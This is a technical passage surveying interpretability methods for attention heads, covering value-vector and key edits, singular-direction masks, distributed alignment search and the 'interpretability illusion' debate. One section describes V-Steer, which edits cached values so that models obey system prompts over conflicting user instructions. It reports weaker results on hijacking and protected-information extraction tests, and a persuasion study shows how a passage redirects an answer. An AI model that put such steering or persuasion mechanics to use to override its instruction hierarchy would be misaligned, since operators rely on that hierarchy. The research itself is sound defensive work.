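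These two outputs point in the same direction and differ only in length, by the factor Z = Σ_j a_ij m_j, which is 1.3 here. This relationship holds for any single head at a single position when both edits use the same multipliers. For example, doubling every value vector doubles the head's output, while doubling every attention weight and renormalising leaves it unchanged. The difference in length matters once the head's output is added to those of other heads in the residual stream.

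*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses scaling to make models follow the system prompt when a user's request conflicts with it. Developers put their rules in the system prompt, which should take priority, but models often follow the user anyway. The method, V-Steer, needs no training and starts by finding the heads that favour the user's request.

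Suppose the system prompt requires English, the user asks for French, and the model is about to answer "Je". For each head, V-Steer calculates how much each prompt token directly adds to the logit of "Je". This contribution is the token's attention weight times the dot product of its projected value vector with the unembedding vector for "Je". V-Steer sums the contributions separately for each instruction. If the user instruction's total exceeds the system instruction's by more than a small margin, V-Steer multiplies that head's cached value vectors by 3.5 for the system instruction and by 0.25 for the user's. The model then writes its answer using the edited cache.

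On a benchmark of directly conflicting instructions, models from 7 to 70 billion parameters followed the system prompt in less than 18% of cases without steering and in 70% to 92% with it. On one version of the test, steering raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate from 6.8% to 83.5%. Adding the sentence "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt didn't raise any model's rate above 32%.

The scaling also works in the other direction. In another test, both instructions came from the user, but one carried the authority of someone like a CEO and the other that of someone like an intern. Zeng and colleagues shrank the values of the CEO's instruction and boosted those of the intern's, which reduced how often Llama-3.1-8B followed the higher authority from 42.1% to 14.9%. This is good evidence that the edit controls which instruction the model follows, whatever the instruction's source.

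#### Cost and side effects

In practice, editing value vectors is faster than changing attention weights. Fast attention software never stores the full table of attention weights, so the attention-steering method in the comparison has to rebuild it for every new token, while V-Steer edits the cache once. On Llama-3.1-8B, generating one token took 10.3 milliseconds without steering, 10.4 with V-Steer and 24.7 with attention steering.

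V-Steer was also more accurate on the conflicting instructions. Attention steering reached 58% to 79%, below V-Steer in every setting, with the same tuning budget. Zeng and colleagues argue that scaling values is cleaner because it doesn't change the other tokens' contributions. Judging by the factor Z, this difference is smaller than it sounds. If a head gives 5% of its attention to the system instruction, 40% to the user's and 55% to other tokens, the multipliers 3.5 and 0.25 give effective weights of 17.5%, 10% and 55%. Renormalising turns these into 21%, 12% and 67%. With or without renormalising, the system instruction has 1.75 times the weight of the user's.

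The gap in accuracy must therefore have another cause, such as the length of each head's output relative to the rest of the residual stream, or differences in tuning and implementation. For instance, in models where several query heads share one set of values, scaling a cached value affects all of those heads.

Steering every head in Llama-3.1-8B, rather than only the selected ones, hardly changed accuracy in the test above (83.9% instead of 83.5%) but raised the share of outputs that broke down into repetition from 0.02% to 0.29%.

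Steering should have changed nothing when the two instructions agreed. The average score on a second benchmark fell only from 55.6 to 53.6, but scores on its two safety tests, for hijacking and the extraction of protected information, fell by 8.6 and 7.5 points. A simpler version of the method, which scales the entire system and user messages, lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test from 66.1% to 57.6%, which is unsurprising because the user message contains the question. Raising the user message's multiplier from 0.25 to 0.75 brought accuracy up to 64.2%, and the model still followed the system prompt in 60.6% of conflicts.

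V-Steer ranks heads by their direct effect on the logits, but its edits can also act through later layers, where Zeng and colleagues did not freeze attention. Their results show that scaling the values changes which instruction the model follows, but they do not separate the effect of the content itself from that of any later shift in attention.

### When the attention weights decide the answer

Some behaviours depend mainly on where a head attends. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave four open models multiple-choice questions, each with and without a passage arguing for a wrong option. They studied the questions that a model answered correctly without the passage but incorrectly with it. In Llama-3 8B, much of the passage's effect went through head 24 of layer 17, which attends to one of the options and copies its identity into the answer.

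Replacing this head's whole output with its output from the run without persuasion raised the probability of the correct answer by 47.3 percentage points on average. Replacing only its attention weights, while keeping the value vectors from the persuaded run, raised it by 42.1 points. The options' value vectors still held the information needed for the correct answer, and persuasion had mostly changed which options the head attended to.

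An experiment that held attention fixed supported this account. The persuasive passage causes earlier layers to change the residual stream at the options, which could affect both the keys and the values of the copying heads. Sun and colleagues transferred the outputs of those earlier layers between prompts that named the wrong answer in the passage and prompts that replaced the name with a phrase such as "a person", which changed the models' answers. Much of the change disappeared when they held the copying heads' attention fixed during the transfer, and much of it returned when they copied only the attention weights from the original transfer into an otherwise unmodified run.

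They also compared key edits with value edits. They had identified a direction in the residual stream that largely determines how much attention each option gets. For the key edit, they removed the component along this direction from all the copying head's keys, then added a large amount of it to the key of the line break that ends the target option. They made each of the four options the target in turn, so an edit with no effect would select the target exactly 25% of the time.

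On factual questions, the key edit raised this to 55.7% in Llama-3 and to between 75.9% and 89.5% in the other three models. A value edit at the same line break, with attention unchanged, left it at 25.0% in all four models and switched no answers to the target. The key edit worked even though these models rotate their keys, and Sun and colleagues made it before the rotation. This suggests that the problem in the coding experiment came from how Pustovit combined the keys, not from editing keys itself.

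Values may still matter here even though the value edit failed. The edit changed only one token, and it apparently added the direction that attracts attention. There is no particular reason to expect that direction to represent a different answer, and W_V may map it to nearly zero. Even a large change to the value would have little effect if the head gave the line break little attention.

Scaling would probably fail too, because it can only reverse the order of two options if the gap in attention between them is small enough. Suppose the copying head gives 90% of its attention to one option and 2% to another. V-Steer's multipliers would change these to effective weights of 22.5% and 7%, so the first option would still have more weight. The same multipliers reversed the order in the earlier example of conflicting instructions, where the system instruction got 5% and the user's got 40%.

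Replacing values is more promising. Sun and colleagues applied the head's OV matrix to the average representation of an option and got a vector in almost the same direction as the head's output when it selects that option, with a cosine above 0.99. Swapping the values of two options while keeping the attention weights fixed should therefore make the head write the other option's identity. The model would then probably change its answer, even though the head still attended to the original option.

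## Editing single directions inside a head

A value vector can hold several pieces of information, such as a name and a position, and replacing the whole vector changes all of them. Editing a single direction changes less, and it can also show whether a model uses a direction that looks meaningful in the weights.

### Four operations

Let r be a direction of length one in the vector that a head's value matrix reads. Token j has the coordinate c_j = x_j · r along it. An edit replaces this coordinate with another number c_j′ and leaves everything perpendicular to r as it was:

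x_j′ = x_j + (c_j′ − c_j) r

In the running example with r = (1,0,0), the two tokens have coordinates 1 and 0. The attention weights are still 0.7 and 0.3.

| Operation | New coordinates | Head output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 0 | (0, 0.7, 0.3) |
| Project out | 0 and 0 | (0, 0, 0.3) |
| Set to the average, here 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | (0, 0.5, 0.3) |
| Swap in the coordinates from another text, here 3 and 0 | 3 and 0 | (0, 2.1, 0.3) |
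| Scale by 2 | 2 and 0 | (0, 1.4, 0.3) |

If r is the read direction r_k of a singular channel, only that channel's output changes. The head's output changes by σ_k w_k times the attention-weighted average of the changes in the coordinate along r_k.

Setting the coordinate to its average makes the channel write a constant wherever the head attends, whereas projecting out removes that constant too.

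### The same edit in weights and in activations

A researcher can also delete a channel from the OV matrix itself, by subtracting its term σ_k r_kᵀ w_k. Since r_k M = σ_k w_k, this equals

M − σ_k r_kᵀ w_k = (I − r_kᵀ r_k) M

where I is the identity matrix. The factor in front of M on the right projects r_k out of whatever the head reads. Deleting one singular term therefore has exactly the same effect as projecting its read direction out of that head's value input at every position. It also equals M (I − w_kᵀ w_k), which projects the write direction out of the head's output. When Gentile and colleagues set the strengths of background directions in CLIP to zero, they could have made the same edit in the activations.

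In models where several query heads share one W_V, projecting r_k out of the shared value input changes every head in the group, so only the output version affects a single head.

Projecting a direction out of a head's input is equivalent to projecting the corresponding direction out of its output only when the two are paired singular vectors. The head in the earlier example maps a "cat" feature (1, 0) to (1, 0) and an overlapping "dog" feature (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1). Projecting the cat direction out of the input turns the dog feature into (0, 0.8), which the head maps to (−0.6, 1), adding a negative amount of cat. Projecting (1, 0) out of the output removes cat and leaves dog unchanged.

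Projecting r_k out of the residual stream is a much wider intervention because it also affects queries, keys, other heads and later layers. Suppose the example head's keys also read the first coordinate, and removing it shifts the attention weights to 0.2 and 0.8. The output is then (0, 0, 0.8) instead of (0, 0, 0.3), so the output of a channel the researcher did not edit more than doubles.

### Learning which channels a task needs

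Ahmad and colleagues edited individual singular directions to test how many of them GPT-2 small needs for a task. They decomposed the QK and OV matrices of every head and both weight matrices of every MLP, with biases included, and gave each singular direction a mask value m_k between 0 and 1. They kept the model's weights fixed.

For OV and MLP matrices, the mask mixes the coordinate from the original prompt with the coordinate from a corrupted prompt x*, which differs slightly and has a different correct answer:

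masked output = Σ_k σ_k (m_k x · r_k + (1 − m_k) x* · r_k) w_k

A mask value of 1 keeps the original coordinate, and a value of 0 replaces it with the corrupted one. QK directions get no replacement, so a value of 0 deletes them. Ahmad and colleagues argue that two sets of similarities would interfere if mixed under one softmax.

Training adjusts the mask values to minimise

KL(p ‖ p_m) + λ Σ_k m_k

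The first term, the KL divergence, measures how far the masked model's probabilities p_m are from the original model's p, and is zero when they are identical. The second term penalises every direction kept, with λ = 0.00015. Training used 1,000 prompts for IOI and for a pronoun task, and 2,000 for a greater-than task, in which the model completes sentences such as "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a later year.

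| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and original | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.70 and 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 4.8% | 0.23 | not given | 0.33 |
| Pronouns | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.75 and 0.77 | 0.86 |

A divergence of 0.21 means the masked model gives the original's likely tokens, on geometric average, about 81% of their former probability. Exact match appears to be the share of prompts on which both models choose the same token. Its low value for greater-than doesn't necessarily mean the masked model fails the task, because dozens of years are correct and a small change in probabilities can alter which one comes first. But the table gives no accuracy figure, so it doesn't show whether the masked model still chose later years.

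The selection is larger than the percentages make it look. If the count covers all four kinds of matrix, the model has about 37,000 directions, so 9% is more than 3,000. A direction counts as dropped only if its mask value is below 0.01.

Swapping coordinates between prompts also limits what the result shows. Both prompts in an IOI pair call for a name, so a channel that encodes "a name comes next" has nearly the same coordinate in both, and swapping it has little effect. The selected OV and MLP directions are the ones that carry the difference between the prompts. The other 91% may still be necessary for the task, and deleting them would be a much stricter test.

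Within those limits, the selection is informative, since it gave a lower divergence than choosing directions at random or by largest singular value. It also favoured heads that Wang and colleagues had identified in IOI, including the name movers and S-inhibition heads, while heads outside the known circuit had mask values near zero.

### What head 9.6's directions describe

Ahmad and colleagues examine name mover 9.6 in detail and conclude that it performs several separate computations. They describe three singular directions:

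- The first responds to the opening token of the text, 20 to 25 times more strongly than to later tokens. Its mask value is 0.53.
- The seventh separates names and objects from actions such as "went" and "gave", with average scores of +3.5 and −4.4. Its mask value is 0.64.
- The 28th responds to names, more strongly at their first mention. Its mask value is 0.97.

All three belong to the head's QK matrix, so they help determine where the head attends, not what information it moves from there. For example, dividing the gap of about 8 between names and actions by the square root of the head dimension leaves a gap of about 1, which multiplies the attention on a name relative to a verb by about 2.7.

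The same is true of the directions they describe in heads 9.9 and 10.0. One in 9.9 scores a name's second mention 2.3 lower than its first. One in 10.0 gives the indirect object the higher score in only 54% to 59% of cases, which is weak evidence that the direction favours it. These results support the idea that a head combines several criteria when it attends. The pronoun experiment is more relevant to the separate question of whether a head's OV matrix carries several kinds of content.

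### Swapping pronoun directions

The pronoun task uses sentences like "So David is a really great friend, isn't", which the model should complete with "he". Ahmad and colleagues looked for OV channels whose write directions decode to pronouns and recorded each channel's average coordinate on "he" and "she" prompts. Channel numbers start at zero, so 9.7.1 is the second channel of head 9.7.

| Channel | Decodes to | Strength | Coordinate on "he" prompts | Coordinate on "she" prompts | Mask value |
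|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7.1 | his, he, himself | 8.87 | 0.115 | −0.453 | 1.00 |
| 10.9.0 | her, she, herself | 9.15 | −0.273 | 0.652 | 1.00 |
| 11.7.0 | herself, her, she | 22.07 | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.00001 |

Channel 11.7.0 has the largest singular value and decodes to clearly feminine tokens, but its coordinate is almost the same for both genders, and the mask drops it. Decoding alone therefore isn't enough to show that a direction distinguishes gender. The choice of operation also matters, because projecting this channel out would remove a vector of length 17 from the head's output on every prompt, while setting its coordinate to the average would change almost nothing.

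The experiment replaced each pronoun channel's coordinate with its average for the opposite gender. It then multiplied the change by an amplification factor and added it to the residual stream after the last layer. The logit difference below is the correct pronoun's logit minus the other pronoun's, and the percentages are the share of predictions that switched.

| Amplification | "He" prompts | Switched to "she" | "She" prompts | Switched to "he" |
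|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | +2.53 | | +2.84 | |
| 1 | −1.10 | 83.5% | +1.01 | 4.7% |
| 2 | −3.82 | 100% | −1.73 | 67.0% |
| 5 | −11.80 | 100% | −9.87 | 100% |
| 20 | −42.31 | 100% | −40.82 | 100% |

At a factor of 20, the edit moves the coordinate of channel 9.7.1 on a "he" prompt from 0.1 to about −11, more than 300 standard deviations beyond its average on "she" prompts, so the model never produces such a value. Since the write directions decode to pronouns, adding enough of them has to change the pronoun, whether or not the model uses these channels. Even the unused channel 11.7.0 would pass this test, because its natural difference between the genders, multiplied by 20, gives a vector of length 8.4, about as long as the natural change in 10.9.0. Amplifying by 20 therefore shows only that the vectors point towards pronouns, which the decoded tokens already showed.

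The unamplified swap is the meaningful test, but its two flip rates should be interpreted with caution. Between factors of 1 and 2, the logit difference falls by about 2.7 for both kinds of prompt. A factor of 0 would leave the model unedited, so extending this line back to 0 should give the baselines. Instead it gives 1.6 for "he" prompts and 3.75 for "she" prompts, each off by about 0.9 in favour of "she". Two further tests, which swapped only masculine or only feminine channels, are off by the same amount. A constant mismatch between how the edited and unedited logits were calculated could explain this.

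If that is the cause, an unamplified swap has an effect of about 2.7 logits in either direction. Typical "he" and "she" prompts differ by 5.4, so the selected channels would account directly for about half of the difference. That is a substantial share for a handful of channels, but well short of full control over the pronoun. The figure also leaves out indirect effects, because the experimenters added the change after the last layer. If they had made the edit inside the layer 9 head, the heads in layers 10 and 11 could have responded to it.

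Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for treating singular directions as the units of computation. They analyse each matrix separately, which can hide effects that depend on several components, and they tested only GPT-2 small on standard tasks. They also note that reproducing the model's output doesn't establish what each direction causes. The masks are also limited to strengthening or weakening fixed singular vectors and can't rotate them. In the cat-and-dog head with overlapping features, both channels mix the two animals, so no mask can swap cat alone.

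### Directions learned from examples

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the directions instead of taking them from the weights. A researcher starts with a hypothesis, for instance that GPT-2 solves IOI by first working out which of the two names is the subject. The method then takes pairs of prompts for which the hypothesis predicts a definite answer after a swap. If h_b is an internal vector from the base prompt and h_s its counterpart from the source prompt, DAS replaces h_b with

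h_b + Σ_k ((h_s − h_b) · q_k) q_k

This is the swap operation for several perpendicular directions q_k at once. With the model frozen, gradient descent adjusts these directions so that the edited model gives the predicted answers as often as possible. On the output of the cat-and-dog head, gradient descent could find the direction (1, 0), and the edit would then swap only the cat component.

Learned directions can fit their training examples without generalising, so they need testing on new ones. Wu, Geiger and colleagues make this point in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), which responds to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). The earlier paper argues that swapping activations along a direction can change a model's output through pathways that are inactive in normal runs.

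Wu and colleagues also applied DAS to the heads of GPT-2 small. They learned one direction for the order of the names in IOI and counted how often a swap along it changed the answer to the predicted name. In the residual stream after layer 8, the swap worked about 70% of the time. In the averaged value vectors of that layer's heads, before W_O, it never worked on a single head. Leaving out one head at a time showed that heads 8.6 and 8.10, both S-inhibition heads, mattered most, but swapping both together worked less than 20% of the time. In layer 9, swapping the name itself through head 9.9 alone also never worked, and it took up to 11 heads to match the result for the whole layer.

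Wu and colleagues conclude that heads process this information in a very distributed way. The zeros are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the measure counts an edit only if it makes the model prefer the other name. GPT-2 small prefers the correct name by 3.56 logits on average, so an edit that reduces this gap by 2 logits usually scores zero. If four heads each contribute a quarter of the required change, editing one alone can score 0% and editing all four together can score 100%. Merullo and colleagues, however, found single components in these heads that influence where a name mover attends.

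A graded measure would show such partial effects. For example, *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), which uses DAS to study syntax, measures how much probability moves from the original answer to the source prompt's answer.

DAS on value vectors also depends on their arbitrary coordinates, because it requires the directions q_k to be perpendicular in those coordinates. Applying DAS after W_O avoids this dependence.

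### Whole heads compared with directions

In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried to change the subject's position and name separately in the four S-inhibition heads. A simple linear model predicted the logit difference after each swap. Their graded score is the mean squared error of that prediction, so lower is better.

| What the swap changes | Error for position | Error for name |
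|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Selected single coordinates | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| Selected principal components | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |

Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which recorded activations vary most. The best assignment of whole heads used heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 for position and head 8.10 for the name. Merullo and colleagues also found a position signal in head 8.10, which may be one reason swapping directions works better than swapping whole heads.

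The improvement is modest. The typical error falls from 1.7 to 1.4 logits for the name and from 1.6 to 1.5 for position. DAS used 32 directions for each variable, so the test doesn't isolate a single meaningful direction. For position, the learned directions barely beat a mask on ordinary coordinates. The benchmark doesn't include singular vectors of the weights, but they may not help, since principal components, another mathematically natural set of axes, gave no clear advantage.

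### Evidence from larger models

Mueller and colleagues also tested DAS on larger models, up to Llama-3.1 8B, but only in the residual stream, and left the attention heads to future work. On multiple-choice questions in the Llama model, they tried to change the position of the option the model had selected, independently of its letter. DAS succeeded in 77% of cases, averaged over layers, compared with 46% for swapping the whole vector.

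DAS did much worse on the carry in two-digit addition, averaging 54% in Llama and performing at chance in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2. The partial success in Llama probably came from the tens digit of the answer, which always changed with the carry in some test pairs. The effect disappeared when the researchers used random pairs.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure with a version of DAS that also learns how many directions to use. For two versions of a model, the method selected just over half of the roughly 4,100 dimensions at one point in layer 7. Swapping them produced the answer with the changed carry in 1.6% of new problems for one version and 12.5% for the other. The rates were about as low on the problems used for tuning (3.1% and 9.4%), so overfitting doesn't explain the result. The carry may not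 exist as a separate linear quantity at that point, or the search may have missed it.

Swapping many directions may change the answer without isolating the intended variable, so a successful swap also needs a control. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) compares each learned subspace with a random one and reports only the margin over these random controls.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) combines the two approaches for pronouns. Its method learns a rotation of the residual stream and a mask that selects some of the rotated axes, so it isn't restricted to fixed axes as Ahmad and colleagues' method is. But a direction in the residual stream can contain contributions from many heads and MLPs. To find which head carries the pronoun, one would have to apply the same search to the heads' outputs and compare the results with those from swapping an equal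 number of singular directions at their natural size.

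## What a successful intervention proves

When editing a vector changes a model's answer, the result supports only the claim that the edit affects the answer. Researchers often conclude that the vector holds the information they meant to change, which involves several stronger claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The output is sensitive to this edit | The output changes compared with an unedited run |
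| The model uses the head's value path on these inputs | The output changes when only the value vectors change, to ones from a real run |
| This direction carries this variable | Swapping the coordinate at its natural size has the effect the variable predicts, on new inputs, and leaves other variables alone |
| The model normally computes the answer this way | In unedited runs, earlier components write the variable there, later ones read it, and this route accounts for most of the effect |

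Sensitivity is easy to show because a large enough push along almost any direction that reaches the unembedding will change the model's output. This happened when Ahmad and colleagues amplified their pronoun swaps by 20.

Supporting a claim about the value path requires editing the values alone. In the persuasion study, such an edit redirected no answers, although the matching edit to the keys redirected many. Even when a value edit works, part of its effect may come from changes in where later layers attend.

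A claim about a variable has to predict a particular change. If a direction carries the order of two names, swapping its coordinate should reverse the model's choice, even for names and sentences the researcher has never used. Even if it does, the model may normally get the order from somewhere else, so a claim about normal computation also needs evidence from unedited runs.

### How a patch can create its own effect

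*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda) describes a patch that passes the usual test for a variable although the model doesn't use the patched direction. The head in the running example shows how this works. It maps (a,b,c) to (0,a,b), so its value matrix doesn't read the third coordinate.

Suppose a token's vector is (1,0,1) in the source text and (1,0,−1) in the target text, where the third coordinate represents a concept. The head gives this token 0.7 of its attention, and the weights are frozen.

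| Patched from source into target | New vector | Change in head output |
|---|---|---|
| Second coordinate | (1,0,−1) | none |
| Third coordinate | (1,0,1) | none |
| Whole vector | (1,0,1) | none |
| Direction (0,1,1)/√2 | (1,1,0) | (0, 0, 0.7) |

Along the direction in the last row, the source has coordinate 0.71 and the target has −0.71. The patch multiplies the direction by the difference, 1.41, and adds the result, (0,1,1), to the target. This sets the second coordinate to 1, a value it has in neither text, and the head passes that value on.

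The third coordinate differs between the texts but can't affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call its direction causally disconnected. The second coordinate can affect the output but doesn't differ between the texts, so they call its direction dormant. If the patched direction makes an angle θ with the third axis, the patch changes the second coordinate by 2 cos θ sin θ, or sin 2θ. This change is largest at 45 degrees, where the patched direction weights the two axes equally. A search for directions that change the output when patched, such as distributed alignment search (DAS), can therefore select this mixture.

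A real head leaves plenty of room for this illusion because its unread subspace takes up most of the residual stream. Swapping a singular read direction with non-zero strength can't produce the illusion inside the head, because that direction has no unread part. Editing the 64 numbers of the value vector can't either, provided W_O has full rank, though later layers may not use everything the head writes.

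### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found the effect in the layer 8 MLP on the IOI task. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and used DAS to find one direction in the MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream just after it. The MLP has 3,072 hidden coordinates but only 768 output coordinates, so its output matrix maps at least 2,304 independent hidden directions to zero.

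| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, without the unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, without the unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing the unread part of the MLP direction eliminated most of its effect, and patching the whole activation made the model slightly more confident in the original answer. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect when its unread part was removed. Every residual-stream direction is read by at least one later component, so the researchers defined the unread part in this case as the part that the queries of the three main name movers don't read. The S-inhibition heads write to this direction in normal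 runs, which supports the stronger claim that the model uses it.

The test sentences had new names, objects, places and templates, so overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result. The researchers also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so finding such a direction can't show that training stored the variable in the MLP.

They saw the same pattern in factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, patching a single MLP direction could change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the unread part of the direction. They then showed that in layers 20 to 35, ROME, a method that edits facts by making a rank-one change to an MLP's output matrix, is nearly equivalent to intervening along one such direction. This may explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME can change a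 fact even in layers that don't seem to store it. A successful edit can be useful, but it isn't evidence of where the model stores the fact.

### The reply and the remaining dispute

Wu and colleagues object to the word "illusion" and argue that the test for it can wrongly label a correct explanation as illusory. Their example is a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input x into the hidden vector (x, 0, x) and multiplies this by the output weights (0, 2, 1), so the output equals x and the third hidden coordinate carries the signal.

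The output weights read only the (0, 0.4, 0.2) part of the direction (0, 0, 1). Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives 5 along the full direction, but only 1.8 along the readable part at this reduced length. Wu and colleagues conclude that the test would reject the right direction.

This objection holds only if the readable part is not rescaled. A patch along a direction uses a vector of length one, and rescaling the readable part to that length makes the output 5 again. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would strengthen their case, but the arithmetic shows that it would weaken it. The test still fails in this network, because the output weights read only one direction, so the misleading direction (1,1,0)/√2 has the same readable part and also passes.

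In the example head, the test works as intended. The readable part of (0,1,1)/√2 is (0,1,0), and patching along it does nothing. If the source and target were instead (1,1,1) and (1,−1,−1), they would differ in both the second and third coordinates. Patching along either the full direction or its rescaled readable part would then change the second coordinate by 2. A representation can therefore lie partly in unread directions, as Wu and colleagues emphasise, and still pass the test.

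Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. They consider an edit that switches only 4.2% of answers a failure to find the variable. They also note that reducing a name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve the logit difference between two names without changing any behaviour. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components in this circuit contribute to the answer, so one that shifts the logits by half the difference matters even if it rarely switches the answer alone. In the factual recall experiment, each direction was learned from a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues note that training may have produced a direction that only returns the source's answer, so there is no reason to expect it to work for other facts.

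It is harder to agree on what the model contains. One could say that two directions in the example head, (0,1,1)/√2 and (0,1,−1)/√2, both carry the concept. They contribute −0.5 and +0.5 to the second coordinate in the target, and +0.5 and −0.5 in the source, so their contributions always cancel. The patch changes only one of them, which breaks the cancellation. This account predicts the same outputs as the one with a dormant coordinate.

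Makelov and colleagues consider cancellation less likely, because misleading directions appear even in random weights and strong features that cancel almost exactly are probably rare. They expect a misleading direction in nearly every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if all of those MLPs took part. This is a good argument about MLPs in general, but it isn't enough to decide any single case.

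### Many explanations for the same behaviour

In some toy networks, many more than two accounts fit the same interventions. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough to search exhaustively.

One study found 85 sub-networks of a network that each compute XOR perfectly when run alone. On average, each sub-network had 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates. The study also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where swapping internal values had exactly the effect that the algorithm predicted. It found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

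Increasing the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median count of sub-network interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median count of matches from 8 to 3,700. Training on several logic gates at once reduced both counts, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working sub-networks.

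Running a sub-network alone tests whether it could do the job, not whether the full network relies on it. Many of the 85 sub-networks would therefore probably fail a test that also measured what the excluded units contribute. This limitation doesn't apply to the swapping test, which intervenes on the full network. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

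They think the dispute over patching is easier to resolve once researchers state what an explanation is for. An explanation that lets someone predict and control the output can be useful without being unique. But to show how the model normally computes its answer, researchers have to rule out the alternatives, and perfect scores on one kind of intervention don't do that.

How much a match proves also depends on which maps the search allows. DAS looks only for linear directions. Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that a sufficiently flexible non-linear map can align almost any algorithm with a network, in which case a perfect match proves very little.

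### Edits outside the natural range

The patch along (0,1,1)/√2 gave the second coordinate a value it has in neither text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that edits commonly produce vectors unlike any the model produces on its own.

An intervention can produce a vector unlike any that occur naturally, even if every coordinate stays in its usual range. Suppose the natural vectors fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1,0) and the second from (0,1) gives (1,1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the origin. In real models, three common methods have caused measurable shifts away from the natural vectors: adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and a version of distributed alignment search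 (DAS).

A shift in the unread subspace can't affect a head's values, however unusual the vector becomes. With attention and normalisation frozen, the head's map is linear, so an extreme edit can't trigger new behaviour inside the head either. The danger comes from later MLPs and attention layers, which can respond to an unusual vector in ways they never do on real text.

A small circuit from the paper illustrates this. It assigns an input to class A if the sum of three units is positive. One of the units computes h_1 + h_2 − h_3 − h_4 and outputs zero when the result is negative.

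| | Natural vectors |
|---|---|
| Class A | (1,0,1,0) and (0,1,1,0) |
| Class B | (0,0,1,0) and (0,0,1,1) |

That unit is silent for all four vectors. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to (0,0,1,0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). After this edit, the circuit outputs class A, as the experimenter hoped, but only because the silent unit now has a value of 0.5, rather than through the units that normally produce that answer.

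Grant and colleagues suggest moving an edited vector to the nearest mixture of natural class A vectors and checking whether it still works. Here that mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the circuit no longer outputs A. But this check can be too strict, since the mixture is the exact average of the two natural class A vectors and the circuit still doesn't classify it as A. The check would also reject adding the same difference to the other class B vector, even though that edit works through one of the normal units.

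An unusual vector can also cause problems later that testing in one context would miss. In an extended version of the circuit, the same edit gives class A in some contexts but class C in others, which would never produce class C without the edit.

The researchers tried to reduce the problem by training DAS to keep edited vectors close to the average of natural vectors with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the shift without lowering the success rate of the swaps. In a synthetic task, directions with smaller shifts transferred better to new classes, and shift size explained 73% of the variation in transfer. The researchers caution that a smaller shift lowers the risk of a hidden pathway but doesn't remove it.

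### When steering reaches the right answer another way

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared steering with an edit whose effect on the computation they could check. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. The state consists of a tally of the moves and a single bit that depends on their order, so the model has to keep track of the bit. The task had two versions, Q8 and D8, with different rules for updating the bit.

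The intervention edited a 16-dimensional subspace of the residual stream at the token where the model had written the bit, so that it represented the opposite bit. The printed token stayed the same. The model then applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of test cases in Q8 and 91% in D8. Edits in random subspaces of the same size had this effect about 2% of the time.

Two further tests showed that the edit supplied a state, not just an answer. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's next state changed to match. When they copied in the state from another sequence, where a different move had come next, the Q8 model followed the move in the current sequence in 80% of cases and the other sequence's continuation in 20%. This is unusually good evidence that a subspace carries a variable, because the same edit has to produce different answers depending on which move follows.

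They then steered the Q8 model with the average outputs of five attention heads. For each tally value, they took the difference between the heads' summed outputs for the two bits and added eight times that difference to the residual stream at the same token. This produced the target next state in 64.3% of held-out cases. Judged by the model's answers, this steering looks like a somewhat weaker version of the state edit.

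The two edits were quite different as vectors. Their median cosine similarity was 0.254, and only 5.7% to 13.4% of the steering vector's squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace. Shih and colleagues conclude that steering can succeed without directly writing to the subspace they identified, though they don't rule out that later layers convert one kind of change into the other.

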